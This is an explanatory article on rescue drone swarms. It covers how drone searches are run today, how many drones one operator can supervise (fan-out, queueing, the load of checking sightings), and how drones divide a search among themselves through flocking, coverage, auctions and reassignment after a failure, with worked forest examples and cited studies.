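# Drone swarms for rescue missions: operator workload and safe levels of autonomy

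## Rescue drone swarms and the people who run them

A rescue drone swarm is a group of small uncrewed aircraft that coordinate with each other while they search for a missing person or survey a disaster. One person, the operator, tells the group what to search, and the drones divide the work among themselves. Rescue teams today usually have one pilot for each aircraft. Swarms are appealing because one operator could run several aircraft when trained people are scarce and someone awaiting rescue may be getting colder.

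### How a drone search runs today

*A Review of the Operational Use of UAS in Public Safety Emergency Incidents* (Ray, Singer and Ahmed, 2022) gives a detailed account of ordinary practice, based on 114 call-outs on which a non-profit rescue squad in Boulder County, Colorado, flew drones between 2016 and 2021. The incident commander runs the whole rescue and sets its objectives and priorities. Orders pass through an operations chief and an air supervisor to a flight controller, who works out how many drones a task needs and when each should land for a fresh battery. A licensed pilot flies each drone, sometimes with an observer who keeps it in sight and a scribe who logs take-offs and battery levels. During a search, another person often watches the video, because it is hard to scan a screen for a scrap of clothing while steering low over rough ground. When the squad is short of people, one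 person fills several of these roles.

The Norwegian chain of command has the same structure. *Integration of drones in Norwegian SAR operations* (Hansen and Windju, 2025) describes a national rescue coordination centre with overall responsibility and police who coordinate at the scene. Drone crews must contact the centre before they fly and need two-way communication and a plan that separates them from other aircraft by time, area, route or altitude.

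Very little of this work is automatic. In Boulder, each flight team gets an area bounded by fences, ridges, water or forest edges, and the pilot mostly flies by hand. The squad's drones could fly a "lawnmower" pattern of parallel strips, but pilots rarely used it in searches. It took a long time to set up and treated all ground alike, although a lost person is more likely to be sheltering in a ditch than lying in the field beside it. It also worked poorly in mountains, where the ground rises and falls under the aircraft. *Human-Drone Interactions with Semi-Autonomous Cohorts of Collaborating Drones* (2020) likewise describes responders who flew manually or programmed a set of waypoints in an off-the-shelf app. Land Journal reports that British mountain rescue teams are now combining manual and automated flight, though people still draw up the plan. In Glencoe, after a ten-day search had found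 a missing walker's backpack but not the walker, a visiting team planned a drone search of 20 separate areas.

That planning affects how many people drone crews find. When the Norwegian police began flying, each drone pilot found an average of 0.1 missing people a year, according to DroneXL's *Drones Transforming Search and Rescue Operations* (2024), and the number rose steeply once the service changed its techniques. A white paper by the Norwegian Police bases those techniques on how much area a crew can examine at adequate image resolution in a given time. This depends on camera angle, field of view, altitude, flight pattern and speed. Used well, the cameras can outperform ground searchers. DroneXL describes a police video in which a thermal camera picked out a missing person whom searchers had failed to see from a few metres away.

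Rescuers in some countries now use drones routinely. Huse (2026), in *Disse bruker drone til å finne deg*, a feature in the trade magazine Teknisk Ukeblad, reports that volunteers fly them in almost every Norwegian search and rescue operation. Huse also gives the Norwegian Red Cross's total as nearly 1,500 drone searches in 2025, which is probably far too high. *Felles ansvar*, the Red Cross's own report on the year (Haile and Meidell, 2026), counts 1,456 missions of every kind, and 905 of those were trips to fetch people whose position rescuers already knew. Only 406 were land searches for someone missing. HRS, the national coordination centre, counted 1,399 such searches across the country. If drones flew in almost all of the 406, the Red Cross made around 400 drone searches.

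Police drone teams seem to find more people when they have more pilots. Nottinghamshire Police in England had 13 drone pilots in 2024 and found 19 vulnerable people at immediate risk of harm, according to West Bridgford Wire's *Nottinghamshire Police drone team achieves record success in 2024*. A year later the team had 20 trained officers and helped to locate 34 vulnerable missing people. The force attributed the improvement to the additional pilots, as West Bridgford Wire's *Police drone team celebrates busiest year in 2025* reports. Two years of figures from one force, in slightly different categories, prove little, but they are consistent with a staffing model in which every aircraft needs its own pilot, so a service must train more people to fly more drones at once.

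### A walker missing in the forest

Suppose a walker has not come home, and the evidence puts the walker somewhere in 4 square kilometres of forest. An incident commander runs the rescue, decides where to send ground teams, and answers the family's questions. Only one operator is available to control twelve drones.

In an invented but plausible example, each drone flies at 5 metres per second, and its camera covers a strip 40 metres wide in enough detail to show a person. Each drone then searches 0.72 square kilometres an hour. One drone would need about five and a half hours to pass over the forest once, and twelve would need 28 minutes, without allowing for turns, overlapping strips or branches in the way. The smaller drones in the Boulder fleet fly for 25 to 30 minutes on a battery, so some of the twelve will have to leave their strips unfinished for other drones to complete.

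The swarm saves only flying time. Its twelve cameras still record five and a half hours of video in total, all within 28 minutes. If every aircraft had a pilot, an observer and someone watching the video, this search would take 36 people. A single operator cannot watch most of the video, so it goes unreviewed unless software checks it.

Supervising twelve drones is more work than piloting one. In *Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems*, Merritt, Jarabo-Peñas and colleagues (2026) argue that assigning one operator to each vehicle stops working as fleets grow. Coordination takes more effort, a shared understanding of events becomes harder to maintain, and small uncertainties can turn into conflicts over priorities or over who approved what. Ideally, they write, a single operator would set the intent and limits for the whole group and could still redirect one drone when conditions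 change.

### What counts as a swarm

People use the word "swarm" for several arrangements that behave very differently if something goes wrong, for example if a drone hits a branch and drops out ten minutes into a search.

In a pre-programmed light show, software computes every path before take-off, and each aircraft follows its own path against a shared clock. The drones do not respond to one another in flight, even when hundreds of them look coordinated. If the search were flown this way, the other eleven drones would complete their routes and leave drone 7's strip unsearched.

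A centrally tasked fleet has one planner, human or software, that sends each drone its own assignment and can change it in flight. If drone 7 is lost, the planner can give its strip to another aircraft, provided that the planner learns of the loss and the new order gets through the trees. Merritt and colleagues built a prototype of such a system. The operator gives a command in ordinary language, and software breaks it into tasks, chooses the drones and sends out their orders once the operator has approved them. One component is called the "Swarm Agent", so the word "swarm" is also used for centrally tasked fleets.

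In a self-organising group, each drone acts on its own sensor readings and on messages from its neighbours, without a central controller. When drone 7 stops sending messages, the drones on either side widen their search strips until the strips meet. No one ordered this change, and people on the ground may not have noticed it yet. The new division of the forest results from rules that each drone applies locally, such as rules for spacing or for bidding on tasks.

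A true swarm needs drones that coordinate with each other and a person who can task them as one group. This excludes light shows and fleets whose drones only take individual orders from a planner. Self-organisation fits this definition best, but real systems can mix methods. For example, the drones might divide the search strips among themselves while a ground station sets the outer boundary of the search. The practical argument for swarms is that they could free up staff. *End-to-End Design for Self-Reconfigurable Heterogeneous Robotic Swarms* (2020) points out that when several drones are flown in parallel, their operators have to coordinate with one another, which ties up people the mission needs elsewhere.

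The idea of decentralised control comes from swarm robotics, which was inspired by ants and other social insects and grew into a field in the early 2000s. An early European project worked with up to 20 ground robots, and by 2014 a Harvard group had 1,024 very small ones moving together. Rescue robotics had its first serious test in 2001 in the rubble of the World Trade Center, where the robots kept getting stuck. Researchers had combined the two fields by 2020, when Peña Queralta, Taipalmaa and colleagues surveyed them in *Collaborative Multi-Robot Systems for Search and Rescue*. They judged that robots could be fully autonomous in searching but not in rescuing, and noted that most results with several robots came from simulations or simplified trials. The study of how people supervise automation is older than either field. It developed around cockpits and control rooms, and most of the terms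 used to describe the operator's role come from it.

### What the search asks of the operator

Workload is the demand that tasks place on a person's mental, sensory and physical capacity. The operator's workload includes reading the map, judging images, answering the radio and remembering which drone is due back. Researchers can measure workload in several ways, but none of them is simple.

Too much workload causes overload. For example, three drones flag warm shapes within the same half-minute while the incident commander calls for an update and a battery warning flashes. The operator checks two of the shapes and forgets the third, which might have been the missing walker. Too little workload causes underload, which is less obvious. After forty minutes in which the swarm has found nothing and required no input, the operator's attention has drifted, and they don't notice that a drone has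 been circling the same clearing. A design that only reduces workload can therefore reduce it too far and cause underload.

Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. An operator may see that drone 7 has vanished from the map without realising that its strip along the stream is still unsearched. They may also fail to anticipate that the incident commander is about to move a ground team away from the stream and should be warned first. Alerts do not reliably help with this, because strong ones can improve performance in the short term while narrowing the operator's attention to whatever is flashing, a risk that Merritt and colleagues call attention tunnelling.

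The remaining two terms describe whether the swarm needs approval before it acts. With a human in the loop, the swarm waits for approval. A drone detects a warm shape under the trees, the software proposes sending two neighbours down for a closer look, and all three keep to their strips until the operator agrees. With a human on the loop, the two neighbours descend at once unless the operator stops them. Waiting for approval protects against bad decisions, but it gives a busy operator more to review, and if approval takes four minutes, the walker may have moved. Acting without approval keeps the search going, but the operator must then notice a bad decision in time to stop it. The level of autonomy can be set separately for each decision, so a swarm could choose its own spacing freely and still need permission to abandon part of the forest.

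### The central problem

Each task the operator hands to the swarm frees some of their attention, but it may also deprive them of the knowledge they need to catch the swarm's mistakes.

A pilot searching a patch of forest by hand can notice when tree canopy hides a stream or sun-warmed rocks create false shapes in the thermal image. When a swarm judges whether the patch has been searched, the operator sees only a square on the map turn green. If the software colours the square as soon as a drone has passed over it, regardless of what the camera could make out, the map could mark the ground along the stream as searched even though the images fail the police measure of adequate resolution. If a missing walker were lying there, nothing on the screen would give the operator a reason to doubt the map, and the incident commander, who is one step further from the cameras, could send the ground teams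 to the other end of the forest.

This does not mean the operator should take the job back, because one person cannot follow twelve cameras and would soon lose track of the search as a whole by trying. People close to the ground can also miss someone, as the Norwegian searchers did from a few metres away. Much of what a pilot knows is also useless to a supervisor. Knowing the throttle setting, for example, will never help a supervisor catch a search error. The designer has to work out which lost knowledge would expose a serious mistake, and whether restoring it would take less of the operator's attention than delegation saved. Shading each square by image quality instead of colouring it plain green might be enough for the stream, but it would not help with a drone that reports the wrong position.

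The incident commander needs some of this knowledge as well. *ICAR 2025* (Hansen, Gjersvoll and Halvorsen, 2025), a set of slides on an international rescue conference, includes a question to Norwegian rescuers about whether today's search leaders understand the new tool. The question concerns drones that still have one pilot each, who can explain over the radio what the camera could and could not see.

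## Estimating how many drones one person can supervise

A first estimate of how many drones one operator can supervise needs only two measurements. Interaction time is how long the operator must attend to a drone each time it needs attention. Neglect time is how long the drone then keeps performing acceptably without attention. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich used both to estimate fan-out, the number of robots one person can supervise with acceptable performance.

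### The fan-out estimate

Suppose a drone needs 20 seconds of attention and then searches well for 100 seconds. It takes 20 seconds out of every 120, or one sixth of the operator's time, so six such drones take all of it. In general:

share of the operator's time per drone = interaction time / (interaction time + neglect time)

fan-out = 1 / share = neglect time / interaction time + 1

These times are illustrative, as are all inputs to the forest calculations that follow. If the drones organise themselves, raising neglect time to 580 seconds, fan-out becomes 580 / 20 + 1, or 30 drones. On this estimate, the twelve drones looking for the walker would take only 40% of the operator's time.

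The "+ 1" in the formula is the drone the operator is currently handling, which counts as working. That is fair if the drone keeps searching while the operator adjusts its route. If it hovers until the operator responds, the estimates drop to 5 and 29.

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, tested the idea by having people race to find ten targets in simulated mazes, with 18 robots available. The simplest robots stopped at every obstacle, and people kept only 1.5 of them working on average. With robots that could plan a way around nearby obstacles, the average was 5.1, and it rose to 9.1 in mazes with fewer obstacles. The controls were the same in every test. The simulated robots never crashed, so people may have left them alone more readily than they would leave a real drone flying among branches.

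Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by releasing a robot towards a random goal and timing how long it made progress. The results were consistently too high, because people in the actual races stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end, or gave it short, easy goals since they didn't trust it with longer ones. A neglect time of 580 seconds from a manufacturer's test flight could also be too high for these reasons.

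A longer neglect time can also have drawbacks. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down raises its neglect time, because a slower robot takes longer to get into trouble. If the forest drones flew at half speed, fan-out might nearly double, but the search would take 56 minutes instead of 28. More capable robots can need more complicated instructions, and the extra interaction time may cancel the benefit of a longer neglect time.

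### Time spent waiting for the operator

The basic formula assumes that the operator reaches each drone the moment it needs help. In practice a drone may have to queue while the operator deals with another one, or the operator may not notice that it needs anything. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added both delays to the estimate:

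fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A drone waiting unnoticed over a clearing performs badly the whole time, so the wait harms the search as much as a longer interaction would, even though it doesn't make the operator busier. If each drone in the forest waits 15 seconds in the queue and another 25 seconds before the operator notices it, the estimate falls from 30 drones to 10 (580 / 60 + 1, rounded down), which is too few for the search.

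Cummings and Mitchell measured these delays with twelve people, each supervising four simulated military aircraft. Operators took 82 seconds on average to deal with a problem. Waiting in the queue took 35 seconds, and waiting for the operator to notice took 264 seconds. In the busier sessions, the waits cut estimated capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on how much help the software gave. The 36% cut came with the most automated version, in which the aircraft acted on their own unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. With another version, which predicted busy periods and suggested schedule changes to relieve them, people became absorbed in improving the schedule and lost track of the aircraft.

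Only three people used each version, so the experiment is weak evidence about which kind of help is best. The long delay in noticing problems is a more convincing result, since it made up most of the waiting in both the easy and the busy sessions. It suggests that making a stuck drone obvious could help more than making it quicker to command.

Waiting time also depends on the size of the swarm, because more drones make longer queues, so a waiting time measured with four drones can't simply be used in the formula for twelve.

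### How effort grows with the size of the swarm

Fan-out treats each drone as a separate job, but a person can command a swarm as a group. Sycara and Lewis, in *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, sort tasks by how the operator's effort grows as robots are added. They express this growth in the notation computer scientists use for the running time of algorithms, where n is the number of robots.

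The operator's effort is constant, or O(1), however many drones there are, when one action commands the whole group. Drawing a boundary around the 4 square kilometres of forest takes as long for twelve drones as for fifty, provided the drones can divide the area themselves.

The operator's effort grows in proportion to the number of drones, or O(n), when each drone adds its own work. Checking possible sightings is one example, and Sycara and Lewis put victim identification in the same class. According to *Enabling Human Interaction with Bio-Inspired Robot Teams*, fan-out applies to this class of tasks.

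The operator's effort grows faster than the number of drones, written O(>n), when the operator has to coordinate drones that depend on each other. Suppose the operator positions a chain of drones by hand to relay radio signals out of a ravine. Moving the farthest drone breaks its link to the next one, which then has to move too and may break another link. By the time the chain works again, the first drone may need attention. Sycara and Lewis expect this kind of control to be extremely difficult even with a few robots.

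Self-organisation helps most with the relay chain, the fastest-growing task, because drones that maintain the chain themselves need only a single command. Some evidence suggests that group commands limit the operator's effort. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (Hussein, Ghignone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which the number of instructions people gave hardly changed with the size of the swarm. But a rescue search includes all three kinds of task, and once the drones handle their own coordination, the tasks that still grow with the swarm take up more and more of the operator's time.

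### Why better flying is not enough

Suppose software on each drone flags one possible sighting every 4 minutes, and the operator needs 15 seconds to look at the image and decide. Each drone then takes 15 of every 240 seconds, or 6.25% of the operator's time. Twelve drones would take 75%, but twenty-four would take 150%, so one operator could not keep up with them.

A drone that never needed help with its route would still flag deer and sun-warmed rocks, which the operator would have to check. At a neglect time of 580 seconds, each drone takes 3.3% of the operator's time for flight problems and 6.25% for sightings. Twelve drones would need 115% of the operator's time, and one person could handle at most ten, compared with the fan-out estimate of 30, which counted only flight problems. If the drones never needed help with flight, the limit would rise to sixteen, and raising it further would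 require changing how sightings are checked.

The operator's main task changes with neglect time, which may reconcile two findings that seem to conflict. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2010), in *Choosing autonomy modes for multirobot search*, concluded that navigation was the limiting task, so designers should automate it and leave identifying targets to people. Scerri, Velagapudi and colleagues (2010), in *Towards an understanding of the impact of autonomous path planning*, found that automatic route planning significantly improved a search for victims but did not significantly reduce the operator's workload. In the forest example, flight problems make up almost three quarters of the work when neglect time is 100 seconds, so it makes sense to automate flight first. At 580 seconds, about two thirds of the work is checking sightings, and further improvements in flying reduce the workload only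 a little.

A bigger swarm also saves less time than its faster coverage suggests. Twelve drones cover the forest in 28 minutes and flag about 84 possible sightings, which take 21 minutes to check. Twenty-four drones would cover it in 14 minutes, but they would fly over the same deer and rocks, so they would still flag about 84 sightings that take 21 minutes to check. When the drones finished, about 28 images would still be unchecked, and any of them could show the walker.

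Even 75% is probably too much. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance became significantly worse once people were busy more than 70% of the time, which would limit this operator to eleven drones even with perfect flying. Sightings also arrive irregularly. If they come at random and each check takes exactly 15 seconds, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average wait before a check starts:

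average wait = 15 seconds × busy share / (2 × (1 − busy share))

With twelve drones the wait is 22.5 seconds. With fifteen it is almost two minutes, and with sixteen or more the queue keeps growing throughout the search. These figures hold only if the operator does nothing else. Hussein, Ghignone and colleagues report that people can need up to 7 seconds to get back into a task after an interruption. If every sighting also took those 7 seconds, the sightings from twelve drones would alone take up 110% of the operator's time.

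The order in which the operator takes requests makes some difference. In simulated rescues, Sycara and Lewis found that people did worse when the screen showed one robot's request at a time, in order of arrival, than when it showed the whole list. Putting the quickest repair first worked about as well as the full list on several measures, and people missed fewer victims. But if the requests need 150% of the operator's time, some will go unhandled in any order.

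### Fewer false alarms, or a second person

Almost all of the 84 sightings must be false alarms, since only one walker is missing. Halving the number of sightings would halve the checking. The table shows the operator's total load, including flight problems, if the sightings were halved or if a second person shared all the work equally.

| Arrangement | 12 drones | 24 drones |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 115% | 230% |
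| One person, half as many sightings | 78% | 155% |
| Two people | 58% each | 115% each |
| Two people, half as many sightings | 39% each | 78% each |

With twelve drones, halving the number of sightings reduces the workload to just above 70%, and adding a second person reduces it to well below that. With twenty-four drones, two people would still be too busy even if the number of sightings were halved.

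Using a stricter detector to halve the sightings may also mean missing the walker. It would be safer to merge repeated sightings of the same rock, or to have a neighbouring drone look from another angle before alerting anyone, though the second look uses flying time.

The figures for two people are optimistic because they leave out coordination. If agreeing on who takes which image adds 5 seconds to each check, each person's load at twelve drones rises from 58% to 70%. The pair could instead divide the work by type, much as the Boulder rescue squad often has someone other than the pilot watch the video. One person would then spend 75% of their time checking images, while the other would spend 40% on flight problems and have time left to talk to the incident commander.

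Experiments give little guidance on how to divide robots between operators. *Teams for Teams* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2010) compared pairs of operators who controlled twelve robots each with pairs who shared all 24, and found no clear advantage for either arrangement. *Process and performance in human-robot teams* (Lewis, Lee and colleagues, 2011) made the same comparison. Automatic route planning improved results there too, but the way people worked suggested that it might weaken their situation awareness.

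### Why there is no universal number

Published limits differ widely, partly because researchers have tested different jobs. *How Search and its Subtasks Scale in N Robots* (Lee, Velagapudi and colleagues, 2009) compared people controlling four, eight and twelve robots in a search and rescue task. Performance improved up to eight robots and got worse at twelve, which fitted earlier evidence of a limit between eight and twelve under direct control. *A review of human swarm interaction* (Barca, 2026) describes a trial in which one person deployed about 100 robots. These results need not conflict, because deploying robots as a group is a different job from controlling them directly.

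The limit also depends on how much awareness of individual drones the pilot can lose in exchange for more coverage. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) had six experienced pilots supervise 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings, using a three-dimensional map in a headset. Pilots scored 0.86 out of 1 on questions about the state of the drones with five drones, 0.63 with ten and 0.61 with fifteen. Their workload ratings rose from 4.2 to 5.8 and then 6.3 on a ten-point scale. Each drone inspected fewer points in the largest fleet, but the total still rose, from roughly 200 points with five drones to 380 with ten and 480 with fifteen. Fifteen drones would therefore be the best choice if only coverage mattered, and five if the pilot needed to know which drones were in trouble. The exact scores are uncertain because there were only six pilots, but the choice between coverage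 and awareness would remain with better data.

In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) consider a universal swarm size impractical for similar reasons. They also found that a recent change in swarm size can affect how hard people rate the work. They showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated swarms in which one drone vanished, then asked them to name its colour and rate their workload. Compared with when the swarm had stayed the same size, people tended to rate the work as equally hard or harder after a slight decrease, and equally hard or easier after a slight increase. Larger changes removed the effect. Watching a clip is far simpler than running a search, but the forest swarm will also keep changing size as drones leave for fresh batteries and return.

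A rescue service therefore has to find the number for its own drones, people and terrain. It first needs to decide what acceptable performance means, for example that the operator checks every sighting within a minute and that no drone sits idle for more than two. Then it can measure, in similar forest and with the operators who will do the job:

- how long drones search before someone actually intervenes, whether or not they needed it
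- how long drones wait for help, both in the queue and unnoticed
- how often sightings arrive and how long each check takes, in the busiest ten minutes as well as on average
- how much time goes on the radio, the incident commander and changing batteries

Interaction time is harder to measure because most of it is thinking. The operator has to choose a drone, work out what is happening around it and decide what to do before touching the controls. Olsen and Goodrich therefore measure fan-out directly and calculate interaction time from it, as neglect time / (fan-out − 1). If operators can keep eight drones working and neglect time is 280 seconds, each interaction takes about 40 seconds, even if the button presses take much less.

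Researchers have suggested two ways to measure fan-out, the number of robots one person can operate at once. One is to add robots until the team's results stop improving, which is realistic but takes many trials. The other is to give the operator more robots than anyone could use and count, at regular intervals, how many are working. The second method needs fewer trials but is better suited to a simulator, because real drones drain their batteries even when nobody is attending to them.

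## Choosing how the drones coordinate with each other

When an operator orders twelve drones to search a forest, the system still has to determine which drone goes where. A central dispatcher, usually a computer at the ground station, can plan for the whole group. In a fully decentralised swarm, the drones divide the search by exchanging messages with their neighbours. In a self-organised hierarchy, the drones choose temporary leaders from among themselves, and the leaders direct the drones below them.

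Zhu, Oguz and colleagues (2024), in *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms*, built a hierarchy of this kind. Every robot starts as the leader, or "brain", of a group of one. When two groups meet, one can recruit the other, whose brain then gives up its role. Repeated mergers produce a tree with a single brain at the top. Sensor readings pass up the tree and movement instructions pass down. Each robot communicates only with the robots directly above and below it, so the brain never has to reach the whole group by radio. If the brain fails, the nearest robot replaces it and continues with the same goals.

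In the forest, the hierarchy might have one brain, three drones under it and eight more under those. If a drone in the middle layer crashed, the two or three drones below it would be cut off until they could rejoin through another one. In trials with real robots, the loss of a drone disconnected some of the ground robots below it.

### Flying as a group

Flocking keeps a group together in flight. Each drone applies three rules that Craig Reynolds introduced for simulated flocks in 1987:

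- separation: move away from neighbours that are too close
- alignment: match the average speed and direction of the neighbours
- cohesion: move towards the middle of the neighbours

Each rule gives a direction and a strength. The drone adds the three together, using weights the designer chose, and repeats the calculation several times a second.

Saffre, Hildmann and Karvonen (2021) show in *The Design Challenges of Drone Swarm Control* that two drones controlling only their spacing can overshoot their target distance indefinitely. In their example, the drones hover 100 metres apart and have a target of 50. Both accelerate towards each other at 10 metres per second squared, up to a speed of 10 metres per second. If they start braking when they are 50 metres apart, they stop at 40. They then back away, pass 50 at full speed and stop at 60, and the cycle repeats. Halving the acceleration widens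 the swing to between 30 and 70 metres, because the drones take longer to stop. Alignment helps because drones that match each other's velocity stop closing the gap.

The twelve drones might search abreast, 40 metres apart, so that their camera strips just touch. If the spacing varied by 10 metres either way, gaps of up to 10 metres would open between the strips, wide enough to miss a person.

The separation rule also doesn't guarantee against collisions, because the other two rules can outweigh it. Horaira (2026), in *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims*, added a hard limit. Each drone calculates the line halfway between itself and each nearby drone, and moves only to points on its own side that are at least a set margin from the line. Two drones that both do this cannot touch, even if the rest of the software sends them to the same place.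 In one simulated test, all 720 runs ended in collisions without the limit and none did with it. The limit made the drones 14% to 23% slower to get into position, and it could still fail in dense jams.

The limit uses only what each drone senses nearby, so it works equally well with a dispatcher, a hierarchy or neither. However, it does not account for trees, and Horaira's simulated drones sensed each other's positions exactly, which real drones under a forest canopy will not be able to do.

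### Covering the ground

Drones can also spread out. Each one keeps moving towards the middle of the ground that is closer to it than to any other drone, until the group is evenly spaced. This is a good way to place radio relays, but it won't find the walker, because twelve hovering drones whose cameras each cover a 40-metre square cover only about half a percent of the forest.

A search needs what Jamshidpey, Wahby and colleagues (2024), in *Centralization vs. decentralization in multi-robot sweep coverage with ground robots and UAVs*, call sweep coverage, in which moving robots between them visit all of the ground. Suppose the map divides the forest into 100 cells, each 200 metres square. A drone takes 200 seconds to search one. Without a dispatcher, each drone can repeat four steps:

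1. Mark the cell it has just finished as searched on its own copy of the map.
2. Send the map to the drones in range, and add any marks from theirs.
3. Choose the nearest cell that no drone has searched or claimed.
4. Announce the choice and fly there.

A lost message usually only wastes time, because at worst two drones search the same cell. It is more serious when a drone wrongly marks an area as searched, such as the stream under the canopy, because the mark spreads to every other map and no drone goes back.

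As a partial remedy, some designs make the marks fade over time, like ants' scent trails, so drones eventually return to cells already searched. This also helps if the walker is moving, but each return visit takes time away from unsearched cells.

### Dividing the work by auction

If every drone simply takes the nearest free cell, a distant cell can end up with a drone that is badly placed to reach it. An auction compares the drones before they leave. Each drone bids the time it would need to reach each cell, and the lowest bid wins. Suppose three drones have to divide cells A, B and C, with these travel times in seconds:

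| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone 1 | 40 | 60 | 90 |
| Drone 2 | 50 | 100 | 80 |
| Drone 3 | 70 | 75 | 60 |

Drone 1 gets A because its 40-second bid is the lowest. Drone 3 gets C because its 60-second bid is the lowest from the two remaining drones for the two remaining cells. Drone 2 has to take B, 100 seconds away. The total is 40 + 60 + 100 = 200 seconds.

The best assignment sends drone 1 to B, drone 2 to A and drone 3 to C, for a total of 60 + 50 + 60 = 170 seconds. The auction instead gave A to drone 1, which saved 10 seconds on that cell but left drone 2 with a very long flight. The last drone starts searching after 100 seconds under the auction's plan, compared with 60 under the best one.

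A dispatcher that has all nine travel times can calculate the best assignment directly. The advantage of an auction is that the drones can run it without a central computer that has to stay in contact with all of them. *Market-Based Replanning for Safety-Critical UAV Swarms in Search and Rescue Missions* (Giacomossi, Haglund and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to prefer auctions, which is that the work of calculating the best assignment grows with the cube of the number of drones. That is a weak argument for a swarm of twelve, since any laptop can do the calculation almost instantly.

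Drones can also improve a poor result by swapping cells. Under the auction's plan, drones 1 and 2 fly for 140 seconds between them. If they swap, they fly for 110 seconds, and the group's total falls to 170. Only those two drones need to be in contact. Horaira's drones swap when doing so shortens the combined distance, although swapping in pairs doesn't always lead to the best assignment.

### Replacing a drone without a controller

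Suppose the drones have kept the 200-second plan, and drone 2 hits a branch 80 seconds into its flight to B without sending a warning. The others can still discover the loss if claims expire. In this example, each drone renews its claim every second, and a claim expires after 30 seconds without renewal.

1. At 110 seconds, drone 2's claim to B lapses on the lists that drones 1 and 3 hold.
2. Both calculate how soon they could reach B. Drone 1 needs another 130 seconds to finish searching A and 60 to fly over, so it bids 190. Drone 3 needs 150 seconds to finish C and 50 to fly, so it bids 200.
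3. They exchange bids and apply the same rule, under which the lowest bid wins and the lower drone number breaks a tie. Drone 1 adds B to its own list of tasks, and drone 3 looks for another cell.

A drone therefore reaches B after 300 seconds instead of 100, and nobody on the ground has to do anything. If a message is lost at step 3, both drones may claim B. Drone 3 gives it up when they next exchange messages.

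The right expiry time for a drone's claim depends on the radio's range and reliability. Horaira simulated 34 drones taking up places in a pattern, which is a simpler job than searching. In the harshest setting of one test, the radio range was very short and half of all messages were lost. An auction-style method with permanent claims succeeded in only 5% of runs there, since one wrong claim could block a place for good. A version with expiring claims, which also let drones move to more important places, succeeded in 89%. But in another test, with an even shorter range and 80% of messages lost, permanent claims succeeded in 97% of runs and a tuned version with expiring claims in 7%. Presumably drones that were still flying kept losing their claims because their messages didn't reach the others.

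A drone with an unreliable radio can thus cause more trouble than one that has failed completely. *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (2025) states that methods for handling faults that come and go are still undeveloped, and proposes one that builds on the hierarchy of Zhu and colleagues.

Giacomossi and colleagues tested reassignment in a simulated search of 64 small cells by eight drones. The drones found the target in 223 seconds on average when none failed, 307 when one dropped out and 382 when two did. The success rate fell from 99% to 97% and then 93%. The auction took 13 to 18 seconds on average to reassign the missing drones' cells. These times are optimistic for a crash in the forest, because the failing drones reported their own faults and one central program ran the auction. Losing a quarter of the drones lengthened the average search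 by 71%, about twice the increase that would be expected from the lost capacity alone, though times varied widely between runs.

### What measured comparisons found

Jamshidpey and colleagues compared the architectures on one task, a simulated sweep of a 4-metre-square arena by eight ground robots. In the centralised methods, one drone with a view of the whole arena directed all the robots. The hierarchy used three drones, each with a view of only part of the arena. In the decentralised methods, the robots moved at random, either alone or with hovering drones that signalled them to leave crowded areas.

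In *Trade-offs of Dynamic Control Structure in Human-swarm Systems*, Kelly, Soorati and colleagues (2024) simulated 25 agents that had to find and observe events in a 100-metre square. They measured how long each event went unobserved. The table also includes results from Horaira's test of how quickly a group restores its pattern after half the drones vanish. All three studies were simulations.

| Study and measure | Central | Hierarchy | Decentralised |
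|---|---|---|---|
| Jamshidpey and colleagues, 8 ground robots: ground covered in one sweep | 99.9–100% | 99.9–100% | about 92%, in twice the time |
| Kelly and colleagues, 25 agents: median wait | not tested | 34 seconds | 42 seconds |
| Horaira, 34 drones: median time to restore the pattern | 27 steps | not tested | 128–186 steps |

Decentralised control comes last in every row, but the comparisons put it at a disadvantage. The decentralised agents in the two coverage studies explored at random, so the results are weak evidence about drones that share maps and hold auctions. In Horaira's test, the slower decentralised method spent about 40% of its 186 steps waiting for old claims to fade. The central planner learned of every loss immediately, whereas a real dispatcher would also have to wait before treating a silent drone as lost.

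With better planning on each drone, decentralised coordination can perform almost as well as central coordination. For a search at sea, *Localization-Uncertainty-Aware UAV Swarm Search for GNSS-Denied Maritime Surveillance* (2026) reports 221.1 seconds for a method in which each drone solves its own small planning problem, against 220.2 seconds for a central method. Sending messages through a central hub doesn't guarantee a good result. *Proxifield* (2026) tested language-model agents in a simulated search for shipwreck survivors. Agents using a central hub scored 8.3, those that did not communicate scored 10.8, and those using the paper's own decentralised method scored 28.8. With five runs of each, the small difference between the first two scores is weak evidence that the hub did worse, but the decentralised method's lead is large.

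Decentralised control's tolerance of failures also helped less than its reputation suggests. When half the robots in the study by Jamshidpey and colleagues stopped working, the decentralised methods covered about 80% of the arena in one sweep, compared with about 60% for the central and hierarchical methods, but took up to three times as long. After the same amount of time, the central methods had covered at least as much. They would probably have done better if the supervising drone had been able to replan around the gaps. The study did not test the loss of that drone, which is the failure decentralisation is supposed to survive.

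The hierarchy did well in both coverage studies. It matched the supervisor that could see the whole arena, although none of the hierarchy's own drones could. Kelly and colleagues got an even shorter wait, 26 seconds, by letting agents work independently until they had seen enough events to justify forming a group. Agents that formed groups too early tended to settle in the wrong places.

The evidence from real robots comes from Zhu and colleagues, who ran five kinds of mission indoors with mixed groups of up to 12 drones and wheeled robots. The groups completed all of them. In simulation, the hierarchy formed reliably with up to 125 robots, but about a fifth of runs with 220 to 250 robots did not finish forming it in time. The indoor trials show that the hierarchy works on real hardware, but they did not compare it with another method. The mission the study calls search and rescue was a search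 for a missing robot. The robots could communicate only when one was in another's field of view, so drones among trees would need a different way to find each other, such as sharing satellite positions by radio.

### Command-and-control trade-offs

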